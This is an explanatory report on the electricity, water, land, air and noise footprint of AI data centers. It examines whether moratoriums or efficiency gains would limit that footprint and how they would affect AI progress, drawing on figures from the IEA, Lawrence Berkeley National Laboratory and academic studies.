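# Limiting AI's use of energy, water and land: whether it would slow AI, and how governments weigh it against growth

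## What AI runs on, and the question governments face

Large artificial intelligence (AI) systems run mostly on computers in data centers, which are buildings or campuses full of servers, with their own power supply and cooling. Data centers have existed for decades and also store email, video and bank records, but AI has made the new ones much bigger. The biggest use as much electricity as a city, and some also take a lot of water and a few square kilometers of land from the district that hosts them. Residents and legislators in many places have asked governments to pause construction, cap it, charge more for it or attach conditions to it. Companies and many national governments reply that AI will bring economic growth, and that a country that builds slowly will fall behind its rivals.

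### Inside an AI data center

AI runs on chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), each of which performs trillions of calculations per second. Engineers mount the GPUs in servers and stack the servers in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. Chips that work on the same problem exchange data constantly, so designers pack them close together. A standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about what 100 American homes use, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI computing. A rack in a data center without AI commonly draws 10 kilowatts. In this field, "compute" means both computing capacity and the amount of calculation done with it.

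Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Fans and air conditioning can cool a 10-kilowatt rack but not a 100-kilowatt one, so AI data centers run a liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the building. Some operators then cool the water in an evaporative tower, where part of it turns to vapor and cools the rest. The vapor is lost to the local supply. Others use air-cooled chillers, which work like refrigerators with fans and keep most of the water in circulation.

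Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for only about 40% of the power a leading AI site draws. The rest goes to other server components, network equipment, cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

The machines run day and night. Making a new model can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and people in every time zone send requests to finished models. The chips also cost far more than the electricity they use, so leaving them idle loses the owner more money than it saves on power. Operators keep backup generators, usually diesel, for when the main supply fails. The plans for one site that serves the AI company Anthropic include 238 of them.

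Electricity demand that is steady over a day can still vary sharply from one second to the next. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics and advises governments, reports in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that the power used by servers in AI data centers repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated load within a second. Operators increasingly install batteries to smooth out these swings.

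### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

The debate uses two units that people often confuse. A megawatt (one million watts) measures how fast a site draws electricity at a given moment, while a megawatt-hour measures the amount it uses by drawing one megawatt for an hour. The two are related in the same way as speed and distance. A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 100 megawatt-hours every hour, or 876,000 megawatt-hours over the 8,760 hours in a year. For larger quantities, the units are gigawatts (1,000 megawatts) and terawatt-hours (TWh, one million megawatt-hours). Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, equivalent to a steady draw of roughly one gigawatt. Epoch AI compares that with what the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will need once it is complete.

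Grid operators plan in megawatts because they need enough power plants and lines to meet the year's highest demand. Fuel use and emissions depend on the total electricity used, which is measured in megawatt-hours.

Data centers with the same peak demand as Britain could use more electricity than Britain does over a year. The IEA's annual outlook, published in November 2026, covers fewer than 100 large AI projects that together would need 50 gigawatts, about Britain's peak demand, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026). Running at full power all year, they would use 438 TWh. Britain uses less than 350 TWh a year, according to the Greek news site Skai.gr in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). Britain reaches its peak only on a few winter evenings, while data centers stay near theirs for much of the year. The 438 TWh is an upper bound because operators fill their buildings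 with servers gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first.

### Training, inference and the companies that build

AI companies use compute to train models and to run them. In training, computers process enormous quantities of text or other data and adjust the model until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent large training run at about 10^26 calculations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, that many would take about 400 million years. Training the final version of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Companies use several times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run.

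One chatbot answer takes around 100 trillion calculations, a tiny fraction of what training takes, but ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users. The IEA finds that two newer uses, video generation and "agents" that carry out long tasks by themselves, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

Training gives AI models new capabilities, while inference spreads the use of capabilities they already have. Operators can switch the same chips between training and inference.

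A few very large American technology companies do most of the building. The industry calls the biggest sites "hyperscale", a term with no agreed threshold, though New York State's 2026 order pausing new ones sets it at 50 megawatts. The owner of a site is often not the company whose models run there. According to Epoch AI's data on large sites, Amazon owns the New Carlisle campus that Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns the Abilene campus that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, the Memphis site where xAI trained Grok 4. A county that refuses a permit to one of these owners may therefore affect an AI developer that did not apply for it.

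The Abilene project covers 875 acres, costs about $32 billion for construction and computing equipment, and takes a few thousand construction workers around two years to build. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Over a year, those rates multiply computing by about 3.3 and power by about 2.3. Computing grows faster than power because AI hardware does roughly 40% more calculation per unit of energy each year.

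### How much electricity, and how fast it is growing

The IEA estimates that the world's data centers, for AI and everything else, used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 (an average of about 55 gigawatts). That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh. The IEA projects that data centers will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world total. Its November outlook projects slightly more, roughly 1,000 TWh under current government policies, as Euronews reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

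The growth in data centers' electricity use is more striking than the total. They used 17% more in 2025 than in 2024, and those that specialize in AI used 50% more. Total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA expects AI to account for about three quarters of the increase in data centers' electricity use by 2030.

Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that sum to rise by 75% in 2026. Together they now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production.

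A projection like this is uncertain because it depends on how several trends combine. Chips and software need less energy for a given task every year, but more people are using AI, and for more demanding tasks. The IEA also expects physical shortages to limit growth over the next few years. Memory chips will probably stay scarce until at least the end of 2027, gas turbines and transformers are hard to get, and the companies can no longer pay for everything out of their own balance sheets. The IEA sees more room for growth above its central path after 2030 than before.

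Three percent of world electricity is not an alarming share, but data centers are spread unevenly, and the complaints come mostly from places where a few very large ones are built within a couple of years.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

Economists call a cost external when it falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. An AI company pays for its chips and fuel, and its customers pay for the service, but people living near its generators have no part in the deal. In Memphis, xAI hurriedly installed gas turbines to power Colossus 1, reportedly without pollution controls. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, then spiked in nearby neighborhoods.

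A government has grounds to act when a deal harms others, because the buyer and seller have no reason to count that harm. They will go ahead even where it is larger than their own gain. The neighbors can hardly bargain for a better deal by themselves, because there are many of them and each loses a little. A government can make the builder count the harm by charging for the pollution, limiting it or refusing a permit. This argument supports measures in proportion to the harm, and a ban only where the harm outweighs all the site's benefits. By the same logic, benefits to outsiders count in the site's favor, such as local tax revenue or a medical discovery that a model helps to make.

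Electricity bills are a harder case than air pollution. In some American regions, utilities pay power plants a reservation fee based on forecasts of demand. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, explains in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) that expected AI demand can therefore raise household bills before anyone has built a data center. In other regions, generators earn money only for the electricity they deliver, and similar growth does not cause the same jump in bills. ITIF concludes that what households pay depends more on the market rules than on the data centers.

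That seems right about the mechanism, but a household that pays for capacity meant for someone else still bears an external cost, whichever rule produced it. If a large new customer instead simply bids up the price of electricity, the buyers' loss is mostly the sellers' gain, and the objection is more about fairness than waste. Bills can also fall. Where a grid has spare capacity, the IEA notes, a big steady customer helps pay for existing plants and lines.

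### Two aims

Some people want limits on data centers so that AI uses less electricity, water and land. Others want companies to develop AI more slowly because they fear for jobs, doubt that anyone can control very capable systems, or think the law needs time to catch up. Many want both. The IEA describes data centers as a flashpoint for worries about energy prices and the environment, and cites surveys showing that people also worry about AI's effects on jobs and society. All of these people can support a moratorium, a temporary stop on new permits or construction, without agreeing on a reason.

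A policy can reduce AI's use of resources without slowing AI, or slow AI without saving resources. If a state ordered the owner of a 100-megawatt campus in a dry county to replace its evaporative cooling towers with air-cooled chillers, the campus would use much less water and its electricity bill would rise somewhat, but the same chips would train the same models on the same schedule. If a national law instead banned training any model larger than today's largest, the owner would switch the chips from training to inference, for which there are plenty of customers. Progress in capability would slow, but the campus would use about as much water and power as before.

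The evidence needed to justify a moratorium depends on its purpose. If the aim is to protect an aquifer, supporters have to show that the new sites would strain it and that a milder rule, such as a cooling standard, would not be enough. If the aim is to slow AI, they have to show that fewer permits would leave AI companies with less compute, that less compute would mean weaker or later models, and that the benefits of the delay would outweigh the harms. If the company builds in the next state instead, the moratorium would protect the aquifer but not slow AI.

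## How much energy, water and land AI uses

A data center's direct footprint is the electricity, water and land it uses on its own site. Its indirect footprint is what other businesses use to keep it running, mainly the fuel, water and land of power plants. Its embodied footprint is what mines and factories used to make its chips and its building. Published totals for the same data centers can differ more than tenfold just because one analyst counts only the site and another adds the power plants.

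### Electricity and carbon

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour used for computing comes with another 0.2 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 2024 figures for twelve large operators. The five technology companies that run their own hyperscale sites had PUEs between 1.08 and 1.16, while the seven colocation companies, which rent out space, power and cooling, had PUEs between 1.23 and 1.46. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts the average for AI data centers at about 1.15, compared with 1.45 for all American data centers.

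Carbon footprints are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which expresses methane and other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Operational emissions come from running a data centre, and most are released by the power plants that supply its electricity. Embodied emissions come from mining, chip manufacturing, and steel and concrete production. Running servers on nuclear power brings operational emissions close to zero but does not reduce embodied emissions.

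Analysts also have to choose how to assign emissions to electricity use. The average factor divides all of a grid's emissions by all the electricity it supplies. The marginal factor is the extra emissions per unit of added demand. Grid operators use wind, solar and nuclear plants whenever they can, because these cost little to run, and turn up gas or coal plants when they need more. On a mostly clean grid, the marginal factor can therefore be many times the average. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, argue for the marginal factor when the demand is new. That seems right for the first few years, but a data center runs for a long time, and the emissions it causes eventually depend on which power plants companies build because of it.

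Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid put the power plants' own emissions at 885 pounds (401 kilograms) of CO2e per megawatt-hour for gas and 2,089 pounds (948 kilograms) for coal. The gas figure includes hardly any methane. At the 2.3% leakage rate they assume, gas escaping from wells and pipelines should add roughly a quarter more warming over a century.

### Water

Withdrawal is the amount of water a user takes from a river, lake or aquifer. Consumption is the part that does not come back, mostly because it evaporates. The rest goes to a sewage works or straight back to the source. According to Han and colleagues, homes consume 5 to 15% of the water they withdraw, while data centers consume 70 to 90%. Consumption determines how much water reaches the next town downstream, and withdrawal determines how big the pipes and treatment works have to be.

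Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water a site uses for each kilowatt-hour of computing electricity. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, points out that "uses" is ambiguous. One version of the international standard counts all the water that enters the site, and another subtracts some of the water that leaves, so two companies can publish different WUEs for identical buildings. Han and colleagues count consumption, and their twelve operators ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour. Evaporating a litre of water carries away about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a site that removed all its heat by evaporation would have a WUE of roughly 1.5 or more.

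AI's indirect water use depends on which power plants supply its electricity. Most fuel-burning and nuclear plants make steam, and many evaporate water to condense it. Reservoirs behind dams also lose water to evaporation, and estimates of hydropower's water use depend heavily on how analysts allocate that loss. Attributing all of it to electricity gives about 84 litres per kilowatt-hour for American hydropower. Subtracting what would have evaporated without the dam, and dividing the rest equally among electricity and other uses such as irrigation and flood control, gives 4.3 litres. Masanet finds no single correct method and asks analysts to state the one they chose.

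Chip factories need water too. One large technology company's suppliers account for over 99% of its total water footprint, though that figure covers everything the company buys, not only chips. Data on embodied water, the water used to make equipment, are so patchy that most studies leave it out.

### A 100-megawatt example

Suppose a site can draw 100 megawatts, uses 80% of that on average, and has a PUE of 1.2 and a WUE of 1 litre per kilowatt-hour. The carbon rows below use average emissions factors for two imaginary grids, one that gets 10% of its electricity from gas and one that gets 80%, with the rest from sources that emit nothing while running.

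| Quantity | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity | 100 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours | 700,800 MWh |
| Computing electricity | 700,800 ÷ 1.2 | 584,000 MWh |
| Water consumption on site | 584 million kWh × 1 litre | 584 million litres (154 million gallons) |
| Water consumption at power plants | 700.8 million kWh × 1.11 to 7.6 litres | 0.8 to 5.3 billion litres |
| Carbon, clean grid | 700,800 MWh × 10% × 401 kg | 28,000 tonnes CO2e |
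| Carbon, gas-heavy grid | 700,800 MWh × 80% × 401 kg | 225,000 tonnes CO2e |

If the operator of the clean grid runs a gas plant harder to serve the new site, the site adds 281,000 tonnes of emissions. This marginal figure is ten times the average figure of 28,000 tonnes, which is the site's proportional share of the grid's emissions. Both figures are correct, but company reports tend to use the smaller one and opponents the larger.

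This figure for on-site water is high for a big technology company. The five hyperscale operators average 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour, which would lower the total to about 320 million litres. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, estimates that a 150-megawatt hyperscale site could consume 120 million gallons a year. Scaled to 100 megawatts, that is about 300 million litres, close to the total based on the operators' average.

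The power plant row covers the lowest and highest national factors Masanet found in American studies. The lowest excludes hydropower. The highest uses power plant data from 1995 to 2000, and I would not put much weight on it.

### The cooling trade-off

At a site with evaporative cooling towers, nearly all the water loss happens in the towers, because the liquids inside the building only circulate. A dry cooler can replace a tower. It blows air over pipes, like a car radiator, and loses no water. But it can only cool the liquid to a little above the outside temperature, so on warm days the operator may have to run chillers, which need a lot of power.

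Technology companies report that water-cooled sites can use 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially on summer afternoons, when the grid has the least spare capacity. The gap is smaller over a whole year. Han and colleagues compared two Nevada sites run by the same company and found that the mostly dry-cooled one had a PUE 6.4 to 10.2% higher than the evaporatively cooled one.

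If the owner of the 100-megawatt site replaces its cooling towers with dry coolers and the PUE rises by 8%, the site saves nearly all of its 584 million litres of water but uses 56,000 megawatt-hours more electricity. Generating that electricity from gas would emit about 22,500 tonnes of CO2e. Power plants would also consume 62 to 426 million litres of water to generate it. Total water consumption falls in every case, but the power plants that use the most water would cancel almost three quarters of the saving. The switch is still worthwhile in a dry county that gets its power from a wet region, but not where the grid is short of power and water is plentiful.

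Companies often advertise "closed-loop" cooling, but Masanet warns that this does not necessarily mean no water, as many readers assume. The closed loop may be the one inside the building, while a tower outside evaporates water. Filling the loops at a 100-megawatt site takes only about as much water as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. But one company building a data center in Indiana has secured 8 million gallons a day for the hottest weather, even though its closed loop recirculates the same water.

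Newer AI hardware may ease the trade-off. If the coolant can enter the racks at 45°C, a dry cooler is enough on its own until the outside air reaches about 40°C, and in most climates it rarely gets that hot. Han and colleagues are less hopeful, because air still has to remove about a fifth of the heat even in liquid-cooled racks, and companies keep signing contracts for large amounts of water.

### Totals for the United States

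Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that American data centers used 192 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total. They expect 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, with AI servers using a little over half of that. They count the servers that manufacturers ship, multiply by the power each one draws, and add overhead such as cooling. Their 2030 estimates range from 521 to 843 TWh. Much of the uncertainty is about how heavily chips are used when they answer users. If idle chips draw 30% of their rated power instead of 20%, and average use is also ten percentage points higher, the 2030 total rises by a fifth. The central estimate also assumes that every custom AI chip in the world goes to an American site, which must raise it a little.

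If gas plants had supplied all 192 TWh, they would have emitted about 77 million tonnes of CO2e, a little over 1% of American greenhouse gas emissions. The actual US grid emits somewhat less per megawatt-hour. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid cite an estimate that data centers cause 2.5 to 3.7% of the world's emissions, which looks much too high. Data centers use 1.7% of the world's electricity, and power generation causes about a quarter of emissions, so their electricity accounts for roughly half a percent of the world's emissions.

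Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) simulated how cooling systems perform and estimated in the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centers directly consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, about three times the 5.6 billion of 2014. Han and colleagues used company reports instead and found withdrawals of 68 to 79 million gallons a day in 2024. About three quarters of that evaporated, which comes to 19 to 22 billion gallons a year. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* gives a current range of 17 to 19 billion.

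Han and colleagues also made the usual projection for 2030, which is that 60 to 110 billion gallons of water will be consumed. They assume that the electricity used for computing grows by 21 to 32% a year and that operators keep using as much water per kilowatt-hour as in 2024. If operators cut that rate by 10% a year, the total is about half as large. The lower figures seem more likely, because one leading technology company expects its own water use to rise by about 75% from its 2024 level, while the projection without savings implies a three- to fivefold rise for the industry.

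Data centers' indirect water use, which comes from generating their electricity, is much larger. Shehabi and colleagues estimate it at 211 billion gallons in 2023, twelve times the direct figure, based on the power plants in each regional grid. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) treats indirect use as the bigger problem because new cooling systems can cut direct consumption to little or nothing. *Water Behind the Watts*, a report from Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors, projects that indirect use will grow by 4.1 to 7.6 trillion gallons by 2030, according to Facilities Dive. That increase alone is 19 to 36 times the whole 2023 estimate, and electricity use will not grow nearly that fast. The most likely explanation is that Ceres counts withdrawal, which includes water that power plants later return. Some plants pass river water through once and return almost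 all of it, so they can withdraw more than 200 litres per kilowatt-hour while consuming less than 5.

### Small nationally, large locally

Crop irrigation takes 43% of the water withdrawn in the contiguous United States, and fuel-burning and nuclear power plants take 42.5%. Public water systems take most of the rest, about 35 billion gallons a day. Data centers' direct withdrawals in 2024 were about 0.2% of that public supply and well under a thousandth of what irrigation withdrew. Han and colleagues expect data centers to account for only 0.6 to 1.1% of public withdrawals in 2030, even without any water savings. Their share of public systems' consumption would be higher, at 4 to 7%, because they return so little of the water they withdraw.

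Food and drink makers take in about 530 billion gallons of water a year. Manufacturers consume only about a fifth of what they take in, so food and drink makers probably consume around 100 billion gallons, roughly five or six times as much as data centers. The popular comparisons with hamburgers and golf courses are less fair. Most of the water used to produce a hamburger is rain that fell on feed crops, and less than 2% comes from public water systems, whereas data centers mostly use drinking water.

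National shares of water use are a poor guide to the effect on a particular town, because moving water over long distances is rarely practical. Each town depends on its own river, reservoir or wells, and on its own treatment works. Data centers strain these systems because they use most of their water on the same few hot days. A user's peaking factor is its water use on its busiest day divided by its use on an average day. For most users together it is between 1.5 and 2.5, but for data centers it is commonly between 3 and 10. A site in Wisconsin that needs water for at most 480 hours a year would use only 23,000 gallons on an average day, but it asked for 700,000 gallons a day of capacity, and the utility has to build for that amount.

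A site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment and evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water a day at its peak. In the last federal survey, from 2006, the average American water system had 0.72 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity. Newton County in Georgia received a request for about 6 million gallons a day, and an official there said, "we just don't have the water." The county expects to raise water rates by 33% over two years to pay for upgrades, unless it finds money elsewhere.

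Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, compared the peak water consumption of ten American sites with the amount their local utility can deliver in a day. Peak consumption ranged from 0.2% to 134% of that amount, and near the top of that range the utility would have to expand before it could serve the site. Shaolei Ren, a computer engineer at the University of California, Riverside, is an author of both this paper and the one by Han and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

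A town beside a large river may still need to expand its water system to supply data centers. The Dalles, Oregon, lies on the Columbia, and Akinade and colleagues calculate that a 250-megawatt site there would take practically none of the water available in a drought, compared with 43% in Phoenix. Yet Anderson and Stellato report in *Thirst for Data* that Google's data centers consumed about 550 million gallons in The Dalles in 2025, nearly 40% of the city's total consumption. Further growth depends on enlarging a reservoir on federal land, which needs federal approval.

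Since 2022, two thirds of new American data center construction has gone into areas of high water stress, according to the Water Foundation, which supports moratoriums. The foundation says this is because developers look first for cheap land and energy.

### Land, air and noise

On-site land use is easy to define as the area inside the fence. The Abilene campus uses 875 acres for about a gigawatt, or slightly less than an acre per megawatt. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers will need about 148 gigawatts of grid connections in 2030. At Abilene's ratio, they would cover about 130,000 acres, less than 0.01% of the country. This estimate is crude because older city sites fit more capacity on each acre, while rural campuses often leave wide margins around their buildings.

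The land used to generate a site's electricity can be much larger than the site itself. Solar panels need around 7 acres per megawatt of capacity and produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so a solar farm that matched the example site's yearly electricity use would cover some 2,200 acres, compared with about 90 for the site. A gas plant would need far less land. As with water, the national share is a poor measure of what a farming district loses when a campus replaces several farms.

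Most of the air pollution from a data center's electricity falls near the power plants, but on-site turbines, as in Memphis, and diesel backup generators pollute the air around the data center itself. Under the emission factors that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid use, which assume no pollution controls, a diesel generator releases about 45 times as much nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour as gas-fired generation. If the example site ran on diesel for a single day, it would emit about 29 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, as much as gas plants would emit in supplying it for a month and a half. Operators run these generators only for tests and power cuts, so the yearly total is usually modest, but people living nearby still breathe the pollution.

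Data center noise comes from fans, chillers and cooling towers, which run all the time, and from generator tests. Residents describe a hum or drone. Measurements in nearby communities range from 40 to 59 decibels, and the US Environmental Protection Agency's threshold for outdoor annoyance is 55. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the agency's threshold is a day-and-night average that counts night noise more heavily, and few of the measurements near data centers are calculated that way. Long exposure to noise disturbs sleep and harms the heart, but researchers have hardly studied the effects of noise from data centers.

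### What operators do not publish

There is no agreed count of American data centers. The Department of Energy had identified 1,479 by February 2026, while one industry directory lists 4,982 (Pacific Institute 2026). Most large operators publish one annual water figure for all their sites combined. Few give figures for single sites, and fewer give peak use. Utilities and companies often keep the promised capacity secret for business reasons. *Answering your questions about data centers and water* (Trygve M. 2026) finds that federal data on the subject are sparse and scattered.

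Analysts fill gaps in the data with assumptions. For seven of their twelve companies, Han and colleagues had to assume that three quarters of the water evaporates. Their seven colocation companies cover only 22% of that sector, which uses nearly half of all data center electricity. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort the literature for *Water–Energy–Data nexus reveals sustainability gaps and priorities for AI infrastructure*. They found that only 21 of 856 water-focused studies of data centers gave a figure for the water used to generate electricity.

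The company reports that exist make it much easier to judge estimates of today's national water withdrawals. Han and colleagues applied the water intensity from another published model to the same electricity figures and got withdrawals of 206 to 236 million gallons a day in 2024, about three times what the company reports imply.

Estimates for 2030 vary much more. Masanet calculated direct and indirect water consumption using the highest inputs from American studies, then the lowest, and the totals differed about 24-fold. The electricity forecasts differed by a factor of two, WUE ranged from 0.22 to 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, and the water factor for electricity ranged from 1.11 to 7.6 litres per kilowatt-hour. Better disclosure would narrow the range for WUE, but it would not settle how to count evaporation from reservoirs or how much AI people will use in 2030.

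The missing data do the most harm locally, where a water utility has to decide whether it can serve one site. An annual average can badly understate how much water a site uses on its peak day. In Leesburg, Virginia, government records imply that a planned data center would use 1.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour on its peak day, while the operator's published average for its sites across Northern Virginia is 0.14 litres.

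## Whether efficiency removes the need for limits

One argument against limits is that technical progress will solve the resource problem without them. It has three premises:

1. The energy AI needs for a given task is falling fast and will keep falling.
2. The amount of work people give AI will grow more slowly than that.
3. Once AI's total consumption stops growing, limits have nothing left to prevent.

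### Energy per task

There is strong evidence that AI is quickly becoming more energy efficient. Better software and hardware have recently cut the energy used per AI task by at least a factor of ten every year, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). Google reported that the energy used by the median text request to Gemini, its chatbot, fell 33-fold in the twelve months to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours. A 100-watt television uses that much in about nine seconds.

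Better chips, which gain 30 to 40% in efficiency each year, account for only a small part of this. Researchers also find ways to reach a given level of performance with less compute, halving the amount required about every eight months. Together these give roughly a fourfold gain per year. The rest presumably comes from how companies run their models. They process many requests at once, reuse stored results, send easy questions to small models and keep their chips busier.

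Some of these gains have a ceiling. Chips can't be used more than 100% of the time, and cutting the average AI data center's PUE from 1.15 to the ideal 1.0 would be a one-time energy saving of 13%. Chip improvements are also slowing as it gets harder to shrink transistors. Energy per task will probably keep falling, but it would be risky to count on a tenfold improvement every year, which would compound to 100,000-fold over five years.

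### Why the total still rose

Total energy is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task. If the number of tasks grows by a factor *g* while energy per task falls by a factor *h*, total energy is multiplied by *g* ÷ *h*, so it falls only when *g* is smaller than *h*.

AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If energy per task fell tenfold over that year, the work they did grew about fifteenfold (1.5 × 10). Both inputs come from the IEA, but the result is rough, because the tenfold figure describes "recent years" rather than 2025 alone. It also applies to comparable tasks, while these data centers also train models. With only the fourfold gain from chips and better methods, the work would have grown sixfold. In both cases, total electricity use rose because the work grew faster than efficiency.

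Other figures suggest very fast growth. Major AI companies reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most companies' models, handled 12 billion tokens (fragments of words) a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion by October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). Its volume grew about 35-fold a year, though OpenRouter was also winning customers from other sellers.

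AI tasks are also becoming more energy-intensive. The IEA estimates that a mid-sized model uses about 0.05 watt-hours of chip electricity for a simple text answer and about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times more, when it reasons at length and works as an agent. A user who switches from the first kind of task to the second cancels three years of tenfold annual efficiency gains.

Ten billion simple text answers a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would consume 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centers use. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, notes that today's data centers could generate more text in a year than all the world's adults could read. If people only wanted text to read, demand would soon level off and efficiency gains would outpace it. But agents can work without anyone waiting for the answer. Ten billion agent tasks a day, at 50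 watt-hours each, would consume over 180 TWh a year, more than a third of what data centers use now.

### The rebound effect

Some critics go further and say that efficiency itself drives consumption up. The idea goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient engines had made coal more attractive and increased its use. "As a rule, new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption," he wrote, as quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024).

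Economists call the extra use that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper the rebound effect. They measure it as the share of the expected saving that never arrives:

rebound = (expected saving − actual saving) ÷ expected saving

*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which every sector of an economy became 5% more energy-efficient. In the long run the rebound was 50%, so energy use fell by only 2.5%. A similar exercise for Spain gave a rebound of 87%. At 100% the saving disappears, and above that people use more energy than they would have without the improvement, which is called backfire or the Jevons paradox.

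AI's energy use per task fell in 2025 while the total rose, but this doesn't show that efficiency gains backfired by increasing total energy use. The right comparison is with a 2025 in which energy per task had stayed the same. AI use might have grown a lot even then, because models became more capable and more people heard about them. The table takes the tenfold gain and the 50% rise as given, sets 2024 electricity at 1, and varies how much use would have grown anyway.

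| Growth in use without the efficiency gain | Electricity without the gain | With the gain but no extra use | Actual electricity | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 156% |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 5-fold | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 15-fold | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0% |

The efficiency gains of 2025 increased AI's total energy consumption only if use would have grown by less than 50% without them. Nobody can observe how much it would have grown. The number of users tripled, which suggests that use would have grown by more than 50%, but without the gains each answer would have needed about ten times as much energy, and companies could not have bought enough chips to serve everyone.

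Prices offer some indirect evidence on whether efficiency reduces total energy use. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If energy were the whole cost of AI, efficiency would raise total energy use only where the elasticity was above one. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used daily price changes on OpenRouter to estimate the elasticity and found values just above one. They measured demand for one model from one seller, so some of the response was probably customers switching sellers, and they conclude that the scope for a Jevons paradox is limited in the short run. They also found that the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price paid per token hardly changed because customers kept moving to better models.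 This suggests that growing capability matters to demand at least as much as lower prices.

*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter's data, found an even weaker link, in which a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. But it compares different models, and the cheap ones are often worse, so it is weak evidence of how use changes when all prices fall together.

Neither study can account for products that companies build only because computing has become cheap, and those products may matter most over several years. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, reports Meta's finding that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts the same for models that reason at length, since their demand for compute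 has no obvious saturation point.

The size of the rebound also depends on the kind of efficiency. Electricity is a small part of what AI costs, so a chip that uses less of it barely changes the price and should cause little rebound. Software that does the same job with half the calculations also frees half the chips, and while chips are scarce, companies will immediately reuse the freed ones. The IEA forecasts electricity demand by counting the servers that manufacturers ship, and it cites estimates that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. Under those conditions, better software lets companies do more work with the same electricity, and total electricity use falls only if they buy fewer chips or switch some off.

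### Savings in the rest of the economy

In another version of the argument, AI's own consumption grows, but AI saves more energy elsewhere. The IEA estimates that known applications could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035 if they spread through whole sectors. That is 3% of the world's final energy consumption, or about as much as Indonesia uses. Better control of heating and cooling can save around 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can save 5 to 10% of a vehicle's. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that AI could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, three to four times what the agency expects data centers to emit.

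The effects measured so far are much smaller. The IEA finds that most successes have been individual case studies, such as an AI tool that helps a Brazilian steelmaker run its blast furnaces with less fuel. The agency sees "no momentum" that would ensure wide adoption, and it leaves the savings out of its main energy scenarios. Energy companies lack people with digital skills, their data are scattered, and in many countries utilities earn a return on new equipment but not on software that would make it unnecessary.

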